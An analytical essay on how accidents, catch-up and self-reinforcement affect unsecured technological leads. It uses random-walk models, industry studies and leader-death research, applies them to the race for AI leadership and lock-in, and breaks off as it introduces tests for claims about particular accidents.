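# How chance affects a technological lead that has not been secured

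## What it means for a technological lead to be open to chance

Britain held a monopoly on machinery in the Industrial Revolution. According to *Decisive Economic Advantage*, an essay that accompanies a study of AI competition by the American research organisation RAND, Britain lost that monopoly as knowledge spread, rivals imitated its machines and further improvement brought smaller returns. Every leader faces these regular pressures. Chance can also weaken a lead, through accidents, deaths, wars and rivals' lucky discoveries. The question is how strongly such events erode an unsecured lead, compared with ordinary catch-up and with the tendency of some leads to reinforce themselves. Luck can favour the leader too, so it is not obvious that chance erodes leads at all.

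### Leads and how they end

A lead is the gap between the actor in front, whether a state, a firm or a laboratory, and its nearest rival. Observers can measure it in capability, for instance by scores on a common test, or in time, which is harder to define. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a paper on verifying agreements to restrain AI, distinguishes two ways of counting the time. The raw lead is how long ago the leader was where the rival is now. The catch-up time, which is longer, is how long the rival would need to draw level if the leader stopped.

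A follower slows down as it catches up, because it has less left to copy. Its own research closes a fixed amount of the gap each month, *a*, while diffusion (the spread of the leader's knowledge) closes a fixed share, δ, of whatever gap remains. If the leader stops when the gap is G₀, the follower draws level after ln(1 + u)/δ months, where u = δG₀/a is the ratio of diffusion to own research at that moment. If the follower had been keeping pace until then, the raw lead was G₀/(a + δG₀), and the catch-up time is (1 + u)ln(1 + u)/u times as long. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has proposed a raw lead of four to eight months and a catch-up time of roughly twelve. For a raw lead of six months, u is about 4, which means diffusion supplies 80 percent of the follower's progress when the leader stops.

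Suppose an accident, such as a fire, stops the leader's work for six months. On these figures, about 31 percent of the original gap would remain, whereas simply subtracting the delay from the leader's six-month lead would leave nothing.

Erosion means that the gap shrinks while the leader stays ahead. A lead reversal happens when a rival passes the leader. Either can happen without much of the other. A gap may shrink for years and then settle at a small value, or a rival may jump ahead after a long period in which the gap hardly changed.

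A lead is locked in, or secured, when rivals can no longer overturn it by any ordinary effort or luck. Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman define lock-in as a drop in uncertainty. Before it, there is notable doubt about how some feature of the world will turn out in the long run, and afterwards far fewer outcomes remain likely. The philosopher William MacAskill adopts this definition in *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay for the research organisation Forethought, but points out that nobody can say exactly how much doubt is "notable". For a lead, the doubt is about who will be in front. Lock-in comes in degrees, so one lead can be much more secure than another even if neither is completely safe. If the chance of a reversal is 10 percent a year, the leader has about a 35 percent chance of staying ahead for ten years without a break. If it is 1 percent a year, the leader's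 chance is about 90 percent.

Another measure of how open a lead is to chance is the effort a rival would need to overturn it. Tobias Sytsma's RAND study, *Decisive Economic Advantage* (2026), simulated two competing economies under thousands of combinations of assumptions and found that a follower gains much more by acting while the economic gap is small than by trying to stop the leader later. Such a lead gradually becomes harder to overturn, and a rival may still be able to overturn it in principle long after the effort required has become prohibitive.

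### When an event counts as chance

A shock is a sudden event that the competition did not cause and that widens or narrows the gap. It need not be random. Historians can trace a war to alliances, grievances and miscalculations, but these may have nothing to do with which country makes the best lenses. The war is then a matter of chance for the lens industry, because nobody could have predicted it from the strengths of the firms.

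George Stephenson, the British engineer who set the gauge (the width between the rails) of the earliest modern railways, chose 4 feet 8½ inches because he had worked with that gauge on coal tramways near Newcastle. Douglas Puffert, an economic historian, treats Stephenson's background as an accident in the history of the gauge. Stephenson had an ordinary reason for his choice, but it had nothing to do with the merits of that gauge over others.

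Some mishaps fall outside the definition because the competition helps to cause them. An explosion is one example if the laboratory skipped safety checks because a rival was close behind. A war that a follower starts to stop the leader is also part of the competition. Discoveries fit the definition only in part. Their timing may be luck, but a laboratory that runs more experiments should expect more lucky findings.

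One proposal is that the United States should race to build an AI system powerful enough to settle its rivalry with China. In *Counter considerations on AI arms races*, written for the research group Convergence Analysis, Mateusz argues that the longer this project takes, the more "historical stochasticity" and unforeseen factors should influence who builds the system first.

### Two senses of contingency

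Contingency is the dependence of an outcome on events that could easily have gone otherwise. The palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould made the idea famous in his book *Wonderful Life* with a thought experiment, "replaying life's tape". He imagined rewinding the history of life to some early point, erasing everything that followed, and letting it run again. He expected evolution to take a radically different path. In his 2006 article *Replaying Life's Tape*, the philosopher John Beatty found two claims in Gould's argument that people often treat as one.

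One sense of being open to chance is unpredictability, meaning that the same start can lead to different outcomes. Gould's example was the extinction that followed the burst of new animal forms in the Cambrian period. Among the survivors was *Pikaia*, the first known chordate and possibly an ancestor of all vertebrates. If the survivors were better adapted, the same ones would survive a rerun. If survival was more like a lottery among equally fit forms, *Pikaia* might die out in a rerun, and humans might never evolve. A similar test for technology would restart a race many times from the same gap, with the same resources on each side, and count how often the same actor finished ahead.

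The other claim, causal dependence, is that the outcome depends on particular earlier events or conditions. Beatty explains it by contrast with a marble at the bottom of a bowl. The marble could have rolled there from anywhere inside the rim, so its position doesn't show where it started. Like fish, whales have no legs, but they descend from four-legged animals and still have the remains of a pelvis. Beatty combines the two claims in a definition on which the earlier states are necessary, or nearly so, for the outcome but not sufficient for it. *Historicity and Explanation* (2019) recounts that he later distinguished events that are contingent *upon* something earlier from events that are contingent *per se*.

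A laboratory experiment has shown both. Richard Lenski and his collaborators grew twelve populations of the bacterium *E. coli* from identical clones, in identical conditions, on a medium that contained citrate, which the bacteria could not use as food. After 30,000 generations none of the twelve could use it, but by generation 31,500 one could. The researchers had frozen samples every 500 generations, so they could thaw that population's ancestors and rerun its evolution, and the ability arose repeatedly. Beatty, in *Replaying Life's Tape – No Miracles Required*, calls this a combination of replays that diverge and replays that do not. The populations had started out identical and diverged, and by a certain point earlier accidents had prepared one of them for a step that the others had not taken.

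Beatty also insists that a true replay starts from an identical point. Many retellings start from an altered past, such as one without *Pikaia*. That shows how much its survival mattered, but not whether it survived by luck. The same distinction applies to histories of technology. A historian who argues that a country would have won if one of its engineers had not died has made a case that the outcome depended on the death. How strong a part chance played depends on whether the death was improbable and whether some other mishap would have done the same damage.

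The two senses also have opposite implications. Beatty observes that the sources of unpredictability make the future somewhat independent of the past, while the sources of causal dependence make the future depend on it. Today's ranking becomes less predictive over the years in a race dominated by shocks, but once a race has locked in, the ranking at one critical moment may determine the later ones.

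### Path dependence and its link with lock-in

Economists call the lasting influence of early events path dependence. Puffert defines a process as path-dependent when its results depend on earlier results as well as on current conditions. Stephenson's railway gauge fits this definition well. More than half of the world's railway routes use it, although engineers have usually favoured a broader gauge.

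The railway gauge has outlasted all the equipment of the early nineteenth century because track and wheels have to fit each other, and a railway almost never replaces all of both at once. New lines also gain by matching the lines they connect to, so wide adoption of a gauge makes further adoption more attractive, an effect called increasing returns. Changing gauge is expensive, and more so if neighbouring railways do not change as well. The economist Paul David named these conditions (parts that must fit together, increasing returns and investments that are hard to reverse) as the sources of path dependence, and together they can lock in a feature of the economy. W. Brian Arthur turned the argument into a model in which random early choices decide which technology takes the whole market.

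Path dependence is thus a property of a process, and lock-in is a state that the process may reach. History can influence a race without fixing its outcome. MacAskill sees the difference as one of degree, with lock-in being little more than a large amount of predictable path dependence.

Puffert notes that path dependence determines who wins and who loses, even when every outcome is equally efficient. Competing firms look ahead and try to shape the result, but their information and control are imperfect, so they cannot remove the influence of early events. Economists also disagree about whether path dependence leaves societies with inferior techniques. Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis hold that it rarely does so where a remedy would be worth its cost, because people with foresight can profit by steering towards the better option. That dispute is mostly separate from the question of who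 gains the lead.

### Why the question matters for AI

Governments and companies now place great value on holding a lead in AI. The White House's *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026) compares AI with the Industrial Revolution, when industrialising nations pulled away from the rest, and describes the Trump administration as laying the groundwork for American dominance. The hope that a lead could become permanent goes back in part to the philosopher Nick Bostrom. In *Superintelligence* (2014), he introduced the term "decisive strategic advantage" for technological and other advantages great enough for the leading project or state "to achieve complete world domination".

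Past technological projects have typically led their nearest followers by a few months to a few years, according to *Superintelligence 7*, Katja Grace's (2014) summary of Bostrom's chapter. Whether such a short lead could be decisive depends on the speed of progress. A leader six months ahead is 1.4 times as capable as its rival if capability doubles every year, and 64 times as capable if it doubles every month. An accident that delays the leader by six months therefore cancels a much larger advantage when progress is fast.

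Several writers doubt that such an advantage is achievable. In a reply that Grace published with her summary, the AI researcher Paul Christiano wrote that new technologies usually spread before a small group can exploit them alone. He estimated that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need to become something like 10,000 times as productive to outcompete the rest of the world, which he thought conceivable but unlikely. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) adds that a very advanced system might be decisive against today's AI but not against a rival's system that is only slightly behind. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) criticizes what it calls the "durable lead assumption" in American policy. The United States had about ten times China's AI computing infrastructure, and $109 billion of private AI investment in 2024 against China's $9.3 billion, but according to the paper these resources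 had not produced a lasting gap in capability.

Being far ahead also doesn't guarantee that a country can dictate terms. Mateusz points out that the United States failed to impose its preferred governments in Vietnam and Afghanistan despite its far greater power. A country with a locked-in lead in AI could have better bargaining positions and better odds in a war and still have to compromise.

*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes a school of thought that takes the opposite view, that a leader whose AI passes a certain level of capability could maintain or even widen its lead indefinitely. In some of Sytsma's simulations, diffusion and the slow adjustment of capital dampen early leads, but in others feedback passes a threshold and a modest lead compounds into dominance. His model assumes that AI can replace human labour perfectly and that nobody loses control of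 it, and does not estimate how likely those conditions are. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) tentatively concludes that the leading country probably could outgrow the rest, but only with a concerted effort to stop its technology from spreading.

MacAskill's essay examines in the most detail what would make power last, and most of the mechanisms he describes matter here because they would remove a source of shocks. He assumes that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do any mental work a human can, arrives within a lifetime and sets off explosive technological growth. Rulers have always died, and their successors have wanted other things. AGI could enforce a constitution indefinitely, with copies stored in many places and the original kept to check them for changes. Digital minds would not age, and a regime could design its subjects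 to be loyal. Rivals have always been able to invent something new, but at "technological maturity" nothing important would remain to be invented. Better forecasting would reduce unforced errors and the damage from natural disasters. War could no longer upset the order if a single power ruled, or if defence became much easier than attack.

A leader would not need all this at the start. MacAskill describes a "lock-in escape velocity", in which a government secure for ten years uses them to become secure for twenty more, then for forty, and so on. Suppose that each stage carries a 10 percent risk of losing power. Ten stages, each twice as long as the one before, cover 10,230 years, and the government has a 35 percent chance of surviving them all. If it faced the same risk every decade, its chance would fall to 35 percent after a century. But if the risk per stage never drops below 10 percent,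 the government still falls eventually, so permanent lock-in requires each stage to be safer than the last as well as longer. MacAskill is not confident that the events he describes will occur, and all of them would come after AGI. Until then, deaths, errors, inventions and wars can still upset a leader, as they have before.

There are three views of what happens to a technological lead before it is secure. The first is that accidents decide who stays ahead, because shocks are large compared with the gap between rivals. The second is that rivals erode the lead by catching up, whatever accidents occur. The third is that a lead reinforces itself until it is secure, so luck matters a great deal early on and very little afterwards.

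## How long a lead lasts when only luck moves it

Economists have long disagreed about whether market leaders tend to stay in front. Sutton (2004), in *Market Share Dynamics and the 'Persistence of Leadership' Debate*, a working paper from the London School of Economics, pointed out that neither side had a benchmark for judging how long leaders lasted. If a typical leader lasts twenty years, one writer can call that long and another can call it short. The same problem arises in explaining what happens to a technological lead. Accident, catch-up and self-reinforcement all allow some leads to last and others to fail. Knowing how long leads would last if only luck moved them helps to tell these explanations apart.

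### The random-walk benchmark

Suppose a leader has a single rival, and the gap between them is g. Over a year, random shocks change the gap by an amount that is zero on average and has a standard deviation, or typical size, of σ. One year's luck doesn't affect the next year's, so the gap follows a random walk. The lead ends when the gap first reaches zero, and mathematicians call the wait until then the first passage time.

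The chance that the rival draws level within T years is

2Φ(−g/(σ√T)),

where Φ(x) is the probability that a normally distributed quantity with mean zero and standard deviation one falls below x. The square root appears because good and bad years partly cancel, so four years of shocks typically move the gap only twice as far as one year does. On its own, Φ(−g/(σ√T)) is the chance that the rival is in front when the T years are up. It leaves out rivals who drew level and then fell back. Once the gap has reached zero, luck is as likely to favour one side as the other, so these cases are as common as those in which the rival finishes in front. The formula doubles the figure to include them.

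Two typical bad years in a row would wipe out a lead of 2σ. The rival has about a 5 percent chance of drawing level within one year, 32 percent within four years and 62 percent within sixteen. Half of such leads end within about nine years, but 16 percent last more than a century. Doubling the lead quadruples these times, so half of 4σ leads end within about 35 years.

A lead that only luck moves can therefore be fragile or nearly safe, depending on its size relative to σ. If the lead is half of σ, the rival has a 62 percent chance of drawing level within a year. If it is 10σ, the chance is about 1 percent within sixteen years.

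### Adding a steady force

Drift is the rate at which the gap would widen or narrow without shocks. If drift widens a gap of g by μ a year, the chance that the rival ever catches up is exp(−2μg/σ²). For a lead of 2σ and a drift of 0.5σ a year, that is about 14 percent. If drift narrows the gap at the same rate instead, the rival is certain to catch up eventually, and the average wait is g/μ, or four years in this example. The standard deviation of the wait is also four years, so the date still depends heavily on luck.

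The table gives the chance that the rival draws level when the lead starts at 2σ.

| Drift of the gap | Within 1 year | Within 4 years | Within 16 years | Ever |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 32% | 62% | 100% |
| Widens by 0.5σ a year | 2% | 9% | 13% | 14% |
| Narrows by 0.5σ a year | 11% | 67% | 98% | 100% |

The row without drift represents the view that accidents decide the outcome. The narrowing drift represents erosion by catch-up, and the widening drift represents a lead that reinforces itself. A constant drift simplifies both, because catch-up slows as the gap shrinks and a self-reinforcing lead may grow faster as it gets larger, as in Arthur's model of competing technologies.

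Over T years, drift from catch-up moves the gap by μT, while luck typically moves it by σ√T. The two are equal after (σ/μ)² years. If the drift is 0.5σ a year, luck matters more for the first four years and drift matters more afterwards. If the drift is only 0.1σ a year, luck matters more for the first hundred years.

A rival overcomes the widening drift in only 14 percent of cases, but when it does, it takes four years on average, exactly as long as with a narrowing drift of the same size. A historian who knows only that a rival caught a leader after four years therefore cannot tell which way the drift ran. To infer the direction, the historian would need to know how many leads survive.

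Researchers can check the formula against basketball, where teams play enough games for them to count outcomes. In *Safe Leads and Lead Changes in Competitive Team Sports*, Clauset, Kogan and Redner (2015) divided the size of a lead by the typical movement of the score in the time remaining. This ratio is g/(σ√T) apart from a constant factor. In NBA games, the random walk overestimated the chance that a lead was safe by at most 6.2 percent. They also studied games in which one team is stronger, which is a form of drift. If the stronger team is ahead and its advantage is large compared with the randomness of scoring, almost any lead is safe. A weaker team's lead is safe only if it is substantial or very little time is left.

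### Why lucky leads last so long

The mathematician William Feller thought people badly misjudged how luck behaves in a long contest. Suppose Peter and Paul toss a fair coin 20,000 times, with Peter scoring on heads and Paul on tails. Futility Closet's *The Paradox of Goals* (2015), citing Feller, reports that Peter is 88 times more likely to lead throughout than the two are to lead for 10,000 tosses each, though most people expect a roughly even split. However long the game, the most probable number of lead changes is zero.

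*An elementary derivation of first and last return times* (Kostinski and Amir, 2015) quotes Feller's finding that half of all games have no tie in their second half, whatever their length. *What is the Arcsine Law?* (Ackelsberg, 2018) calculates that in more than half of long, evenly matched games, one side leads for at least 85 percent of the time. If two equally able laboratories started level and raced for twenty years, one would probably lead for at least seventeen years, and there would be an even chance that the lead never changed hands in the last ten.

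The mistake comes from a loose idea of the law of averages. Over many tosses, the *proportion* of heads approaches one half, but nothing pulls the *difference* between the numbers of heads and tails back to zero. After 10,000 tosses the difference is typically about 100, which barely affects the proportion. It would typically take another 10,000 tosses for the difference to change by that much again, and it might grow instead of shrinking.

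The average duration of a lead under pure luck is infinite, even though every such lead eventually ends. Kostinski and Amir show this by counting the possible paths of a coin-tossing game. The chance that N tosses pass without a tie falls in proportion to 1/√N, so it halves when the number of tosses quadruples. The average wait for a tie is the sum of these chances over all N, and they shrink too slowly for the sum to be finite. A few very long leads dominate the average, so the median is a better guide to what usually happens.

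Luck can also make a lead look as though it is becoming secure. Among leaders that started 2σ ahead and are still in front after sixteen years, the average gap is 5.2σ. The average has risen only because the unlucky leaders have dropped out of the count. A leader that survives the first year has about a 12 percent chance of losing its lead in the second, but one that survives sixteen years has only about a 3 percent chance of losing it in the seventeenth. Someone who studied only the survivors might wrongly conclude that leads reinforce themselves.

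### What a long lead proves

Denrell (2004), in *Random Walks and Sustained Competitive Advantage*, applied this to business strategy. When one firm earns more than its competitors for years, researchers often credit some advantage it had from the start, such as better management, even if they cannot observe it. Denrell showed that lasting differences in profit may be very likely even among firms that began identical. In his model, firms compete by choosing how much to produce, and each firm's costs follow a random walk. A firm whose costs fall by luck keeps those lower costs until further luck changes them, so its profits stay high. He concluded that persistent profit is not necessarily strong evidence of superior ability, though people may still find it persuasive because they do not expect chance to produce such a long lead.

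A long lead can be weak evidence that leads reinforce themselves. Suppose a leader that started 2σ ahead has stayed in front for sixteen years. Luck alone would produce such a record 38 percent of the time, and the widening drift in the table would produce it 87 percent of the time. An observer who had thought the two explanations equally likely should now give self-reinforcement a probability of about 69 percent and luck alone about 31 percent. The same record is much stronger evidence against steady catch-up, because only 2 percent of leads would last sixteen years with the narrowing drift, and luck alone makes such a lead eighteen times as likely.

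One long lead therefore helps to rule out rapid erosion, but it hardly helps to tell luck from self-reinforcement. Telling them apart requires looking at many leads and counting how many ended.

### A test on 45 Japanese industries

In a 2004 working paper, Sutton tracked the market shares of the leading firms in 45 Japanese manufacturing industries between 1974 and 1999, with at least 23 years of records for each. The industries include beer, margarine, cameras, lifts and ballpoint pens. He chose Japan partly because mergers were rare there. Only one merger involved leading firms, so a change of leader almost always meant that one company had outsold another.

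To compare these industries with a random walk, Sutton needed shocks that did not depend on who was ahead. He found that larger firms' shares swung by more percentage points from year to year, with the variance of the change proportional to the share, and that using the square roots of the shares removed this difference. The yearly changes of the top two firms had a correlation of only 0.01, so he could treat their luck as independent. Four highly concentrated industries were exceptions, but leaving them out did not materially change his conclusions. He then simulated a random walk for each industry, with steps drawn from the changes recorded there, and added up the chances that the second firm would overtake the first.

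In the fifteen years after the fifth year of the records, the second firm overtook the leader in 11 industries. The random walk predicted 14.7, with a 95 percent interval from 9.4 to 18.9, so luck could explain the shortfall. Sutton repeated the exercise from four different starting years. The number of overtakings tended to be lower than predicted, and in two of the four runs it was outside the interval.

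Another of Sutton's tests did not require an estimate of the size of the shocks. In 18 industries, the top two firms had drawn level early enough for him to track what followed. He split the remaining years into two equal halves. If luck alone moved the gap, each industry would have an even chance of a further crossing in the second half, just as in Feller's coin games. Sutton would then expect crossings in nine industries, but he found them in five. Luck would produce five or fewer about 4.8 percent of the time. This is just significant at the usual 5 percent level in a one-sided test of whether leads last longer than luck predicts, but not in a two-sided test that also allows for shorter leads.

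*Market Share Dynamics and the "Persistence of Leadership" Debate* (Sutton, 2007), the article that grew out of the working paper, cautiously concludes that leadership lasts longer than the benchmark in at least some industries. On average, then, leads in the industries studied behaved roughly as if only luck moved them, with perhaps a modest tendency to last longer. They showed no sign of the rapid, general erosion that a strong narrowing drift would produce.

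The average can be near the benchmark even when something besides luck moves the lead in individual industries. If half of all leads had the widening drift in the table and half had the narrowing one, rivals would draw level within four years in 38 percent of cases, compared with 32 percent under luck alone, and within sixteen years in 56 percent, compared with 62 percent. There would be more early overtakings and fewer later ones than under luck alone. Sutton's count shows this pattern. Nine of the 11 overtakings happened in the first five years, when the random walk predicted 8.2, and two happened in the next ten, when it predicted 6.5. The numbers are too small for this to be more than a hint.

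His descriptions of individual industries fit a mixture better than a single law:

- Cash registers changed from electromagnetic to electronic machines and then to networks linked by computer, and successive firms gained ground as each had a technical advantage.
- Margarine makers also introduced new varieties very quickly, but rivals copied every success at once and market shares hardly moved.
- In beer, novel bottles and cans had little effect in the late 1970s. In the 1980s Asahi, then the fourth-largest brewer, launched a dry beer that rivals were slow to answer, and it rose to second place.
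- In photocopiers, an innovative firm that ranked third in 1974 gradually overtook the leader, after which the two shared first place for 15 years.

Sutton doubts that anyone could have predicted these differences from what an outsider could measure at the start. Much depended on what each firm believed about its rivals. In pocket calculators, the top two firms both innovated more and gained market share, while the smaller firms declined. He suggests that early accidental successes may have led firms in different industries to choose different strategies. If so, luck helped to set the drift as well as moving the gap, and it would be difficult to separate the effects of chance from those of regular forces. He also warns that his average might change if different industries were selected.

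### Young markets behave differently

Most of Sutton's industries were well established, and three features of his evidence may not carry over to a new technology. He measured market share, which can stay the same while another company takes the technical lead. No yearly shock in his records was larger than about three standard deviations, whereas a breakthrough in a young field might reorder the whole ranking. And no company that entered during the period overtook a leader, but in a new field the eventual winner may not yet exist.

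Golder and Tellis (1993), in *Pioneer Advantage*, studied the first firms to sell in new product categories. Earlier researchers had relied mainly on surveys of surviving businesses, which leave out failed pioneers and let successful latecomers remember themselves as first. Golder and Tellis instead used books and periodicals, where possible ones written at the time. Financial magazines of the 1960s, for instance, described Howard Johnson's, rather than McDonald's, as the pioneer of restaurant franchising.

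In Golder and Tellis's main sample of 36 categories, 47 percent of pioneers had failed, meaning they no longer sold in the category under their original brand name. The rate was 67 percent for durable goods and 28 percent for nondurable ones, which Golder and Tellis attribute to faster technological change in durables. Only four pioneers, or 11 percent, still led their markets. In the 16 categories that began after the Second World War, the pioneer led for a median of five years. The mean was twelve years because a few long leads raised it.

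Leads this short are hard, though not impossible, to explain by luck alone. A median of five years corresponds to a starting lead of about 1.5σ. Given when the 16 post-war categories began, luck alone would have left about four pioneers that no rival had overtaken by 1990. Only one, RCA in colour television, was in front. This suggests that rivals were systematically catching up. But the benchmark assumes a single rival. A pioneer may face dozens, and one lucky rival can end the lead early even if none is systematically catching up.

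The figures, including the failure rate, also depend partly on how markets are defined. Golder and Tellis count 3M's Thermofax as the pioneer in copying machines and Xerox as a later entrant. Lieberman and Montgomery, in *First-mover/pioneer strategies* (2012), object that Xerox pioneered a different market, for plain-paper copiers. Golder and Tellis had made a reasonable case for broad categories. They argued that if categories were narrow enough, every leader could count as a pioneer, and no evidence could refute the idea that pioneers have an advantage. They also found no greater rewards for pioneers in the narrower categories they examined, such as light beer and diet cola.

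Pioneering can be worthwhile even if the lead is later lost. Lieberman and Montgomery cite evidence that pioneers are more profitable than followers for the first 12 to 14 years and less profitable after that. They also think technological leadership is harder to keep where progress is rapid, because rivals have more chances to overtake the leader by moving to a newer technology first. This is consistent with the higher failure rate in durable goods.

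Golder and Tellis found much more stability among the firms they call early leaders, which had the largest share when a market began to grow quickly. These firms entered an average of 13 years after the pioneer. Only 8 percent of them had failed, and 53 percent still led their markets. Golder and Tellis credit these firms' willingness to commit large resources to building the market, although such commitment is hard to separate from the luck of entering at the right time. Sutton's near-random pattern may therefore be a fair guide once a market has taken shape, but it probably overstates how long the first leads last. The boundary between the two periods is often clear only in retrospect, which makes turnover among AI models harder to interpret.

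## The view that accidents decide who stays ahead

Richard Ned Lebow, a political scientist who uses counterfactuals to study history, has argued that the First World War might never have happened if Archduke Franz Ferdinand had survived his visit to Sarajevo in June 1914. Lebow thinks several largely independent developments happened to come together that year, and that Europe might have stayed at peace if it had got through the next few years. Many historians think instead that some other incident would soon have started the war. The assassination almost didn't happen. A first attack that morning had failed, and the gunman got his chance only because the archduke's driver took a wrong turn.

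The same reasoning can apply to a technological lead. A state or firm that is slightly ahead may owe its position to a handful of people, one or two projects and a few decisions that turned out well. If one of these had failed, a rival might have been in front. Accidents would then explain why the leader came first, though good institutions or a sound strategy may have made it a contender.

### Why small leads are exposed

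If a leader's progress depends on four independent projects, each with an even chance of success, there is a 6 percent chance that all four fail. With a hundred such projects, total failure would be practically impossible, and there would be about a 96 percent chance that between 40 and 60 succeed. Similarly, Denrell, Fang and Liu (2015), in *Chance Explanations in the Management Sciences*, report that growth rates vary less among large firms than among small ones. One explanation is that a large firm consists of many units whose good and bad luck partly cancel. But a large organisation's lead in a field is still exposed to chance if it depends on a single team.

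Denrell, Fang and Liu argue that management scholars should try luck as an explanation before looking for systematic causes. They build on Denrell's earlier finding that luck alone can keep one of several identical firms ahead for years. They accept that events have causes and that someone could reconstruct everything that contributed to a firm's growth. Treating those events as random is a simplification, justified if the details would add little to the explanation.

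Luck can also become more important as competitors become more capable. If the spread of skill is twice the spread of luck, luck accounts for 20 percent of the variance in results. If weaker competitors then drop out and the spread of skill halves, luck accounts for 50 percent, even though the remaining competitors are better on average. The investment strategist Michael Mauboussin calls this the paradox of skill. It suggests that accidents should matter most in a close race between excellent, similarly skilled laboratories.

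There is some evidence that luck dominates firm growth. If lasting advantages drove growth, a firm that grew quickly in one period should tend to grow quickly in the next. According to Denrell, Fang and Liu, the correlation between growth in successive periods is very small and often negative. They also cite a study by the management scholar Daniel Levinthal, who modelled a firm's resources as a random walk and found that firms differed in drift, but more in the size of their shocks.

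Very good and very bad years are also much more common than a normal distribution implies. Growth rates fit a Laplace distribution, under which a firm should suffer a setback of at least four standard deviations about once in 570 years, compared with about once in 32,000 years under a normal distribution. A single setback of that size would wipe out a 4σ lead, which ordinary luck would typically take decades to erase. However, these figures describe firms in general. The market leaders in Sutton's records had no shocks that large, so such setbacks may be rarer among established leaders.

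### Rerunning a market

Nobody can rerun a technological race to see whether the same side wins again, but Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) did something similar with pop songs in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, a project known as Music Lab. They recruited 14,341 people, mostly through a website for teenagers, and let them listen to, rate and download 48 songs by unknown bands. Some participants saw only the names of the bands and songs. The others also saw how many times earlier participants had downloaded each song. The researchers randomly assigned this second group to eight separate "worlds". Every song started with no downloads in each world, and participants saw only their own world's counts. The researchers used the choices of people who saw no counts to measure each song's quality, meaning its appeal to this audience.

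The researchers ran two versions of the experiment. The first showed the songs in a grid in random order, and the second showed them in a column with the most downloaded at the top. In both versions, all eight worlds made popular songs more popular and unpopular songs less popular than they were among people who chose independently. A song's share of downloads also varied more between worlds than between groups of independent choosers. Both effects were stronger in the second version. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible. Songs of middling quality varied most in rank.

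This is contingency in the sense of unpredictability, but the differences grew out of many small early choices rather than a single accident. *Leading the Herd Astray* (Salganik and Watts, 2008) came closer to testing the effect of one large shock. Its 12,207 participants used a similar market. Once the songs had built up real download counts, the researchers reversed the ranking in two worlds. The most popular song swapped counts with the least popular, the second most popular with the 47th, and so on. For most songs, the false popularity partly became real, but the very best songs eventually recovered.

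Researchers disagree about how lasting these effects were. In *Self-Correcting Dynamics in Social Influence Processes* (2019), the sociologist Arnout van de Rijt reanalysed both experiments and concluded that participants had been correcting the early accidents when the trials ended. He split the downloads in each world of the 2006 study into an earlier and a later half, and measured the correlation between the ranking by downloads and the ranking by quality (1 means the rankings are identical, 0 that they are unrelated). Correction was nearly complete in the version with the grid, where the download counts were less prominent. The average correlation rose from 0.63 to 0.78, and independent choices would have produced 0.79. Correction was further from complete in the version with the ranked column, where the counts were more prominent. The average correlation there rose from 0.57 to 0.66,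 compared with 0.75 for independent choices, and it fell in one of the eight worlds.

His figures for the reversed rankings show the same tendency. Among the later participants in one world, the song that had dropped from first place to last beat its replacement by 99 downloads to 58. In the other world, it led by only 75 to 74.

In Van de Rijt's explanation of recovery, an inferior option can keep its lead only if the share of people who choose it next is at least as large as the share who chose it before. Suppose 15 percent of people would choose an option on their own, but by accident 95 percent of the first group do. If the next group gives equal weight to its own taste and the option's popularity, 55 percent choose it, and its overall share falls to 75 percent. The third group sees this lower figure, so only 45 percent choose it. The early accident still influences each later group,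 but less each time.

To see whether the shrinking continued, he ran a longer experiment with 5,068 people and seven choices between two options. He gave the less popular option in each pair a false lead of about 93 percent to 7. About half of the first 100 participants chose it, but the other option eventually won a majority in all seven cases. In another version, participants saw only the options that two earlier participants had chosen, and if both had chosen the same one, the computer repeated that choice. Under these rules, the less popular option locked in for two of the seven questions.

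The experiments support only a limited version of this view. An accident can determine the order among rivals of similar quality and put a weaker rival in front for a while, but a clearly better rival tends to recover if people can still choose it. Van de Rijt accepts that a temporary distortion may still bring large profits and losses. The effects of an accident could also last longer in technology than in music, because a company that sells more can spend more on research, while a song does not improve when people download it.

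### When a leader dies

If leads depend on a few people, the death of one of them should change the outcome. But countries and firms often replace leaders because of how well or badly things are going. *National Leadership and Economic Growth* cites evidence that coups are less likely when growth is good, and that American presidents are less likely to win re-election during recessions. A change in growth after a change of leader may therefore reflect conditions that were already affecting both.

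Jones and Olken (2005), in *Do Leaders Matter?*, avoided this problem by studying national leaders who died in office of natural causes or in accidents, because the timing of such deaths appears unrelated to the economy. According to a Kellogg Insight article on their research, also titled *Do Leaders Matter?*, they collected data on 1,108 leaders from 130 countries between 1945 and 2000. Of these leaders, 65 died in office of natural causes and 12 in accidents. Jones and Olken found robust evidence that growth shifted after these deaths. The effects were strongest in autocracies, where rulers face fewer constraints. Leaders also seemed to affect policy, particularly monetary policy.

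A change in growth can matter more than a single setback because its effect accumulates each year. Suppose a country's economy is 10 percent larger than its rival's and both are growing at the same rate. If a new ruler lowers the leading country's annual growth by one percentage point, the lead disappears in about ten years. In the random walk, the previous leader's death has changed the drift as well as the current gap. A leader's death can also raise a country's growth. *Do Leaders Matter?*, an early draft by Jones and Olken (2003), reported that growth tended to improve substantially after an autocrat died, but the abstract of the published version does not repeat this claim.

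Later research disagrees about where leaders matter. Berry and Fowler (2021) developed a test in *Leadership or luck?* to separate the effects of leaders from chance variation. They also found significant effects for political leaders, particularly outside democracies. But Easterly and Pennings found that leaders in non-democratic countries were no more likely than those in democracies to have a statistically significant effect on growth. So the evidence that individual leaders matter is stronger than the evidence that they matter mainly in autocracies.

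Companies may be different. *Leadership or luck?* also reports little evidence that chief executives influence their firms' performance. If they have little influence, a chief executive's death would rarely end a firm's lead, even if luck largely determined the firm's fortunes. A chief engineer or scientist may be harder to replace, but neither study measured that. National growth is also only a rough guide to technological leadership.

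Deaths of national leaders are also rare. The 77 deaths in Jones and Olken's data work out to at least one per 93 years of a country's history, which implies roughly a 10 percent chance during a ten-year lead. A programme that depends on several people runs a greater risk. If five people are indispensable and each has a 1 percent chance of dying in any year, the chance of losing at least one within ten years is about 39 percent.

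### Testing a claim about a particular accident

Average effects do not show whether a particular accident decided a particular race. Writers have claimed this about the death of Sergei Korolev, the chief designer of the Soviet space programme, and about the crashes of the Comet, a British jet airliner. Such a claim should meet three conditions.

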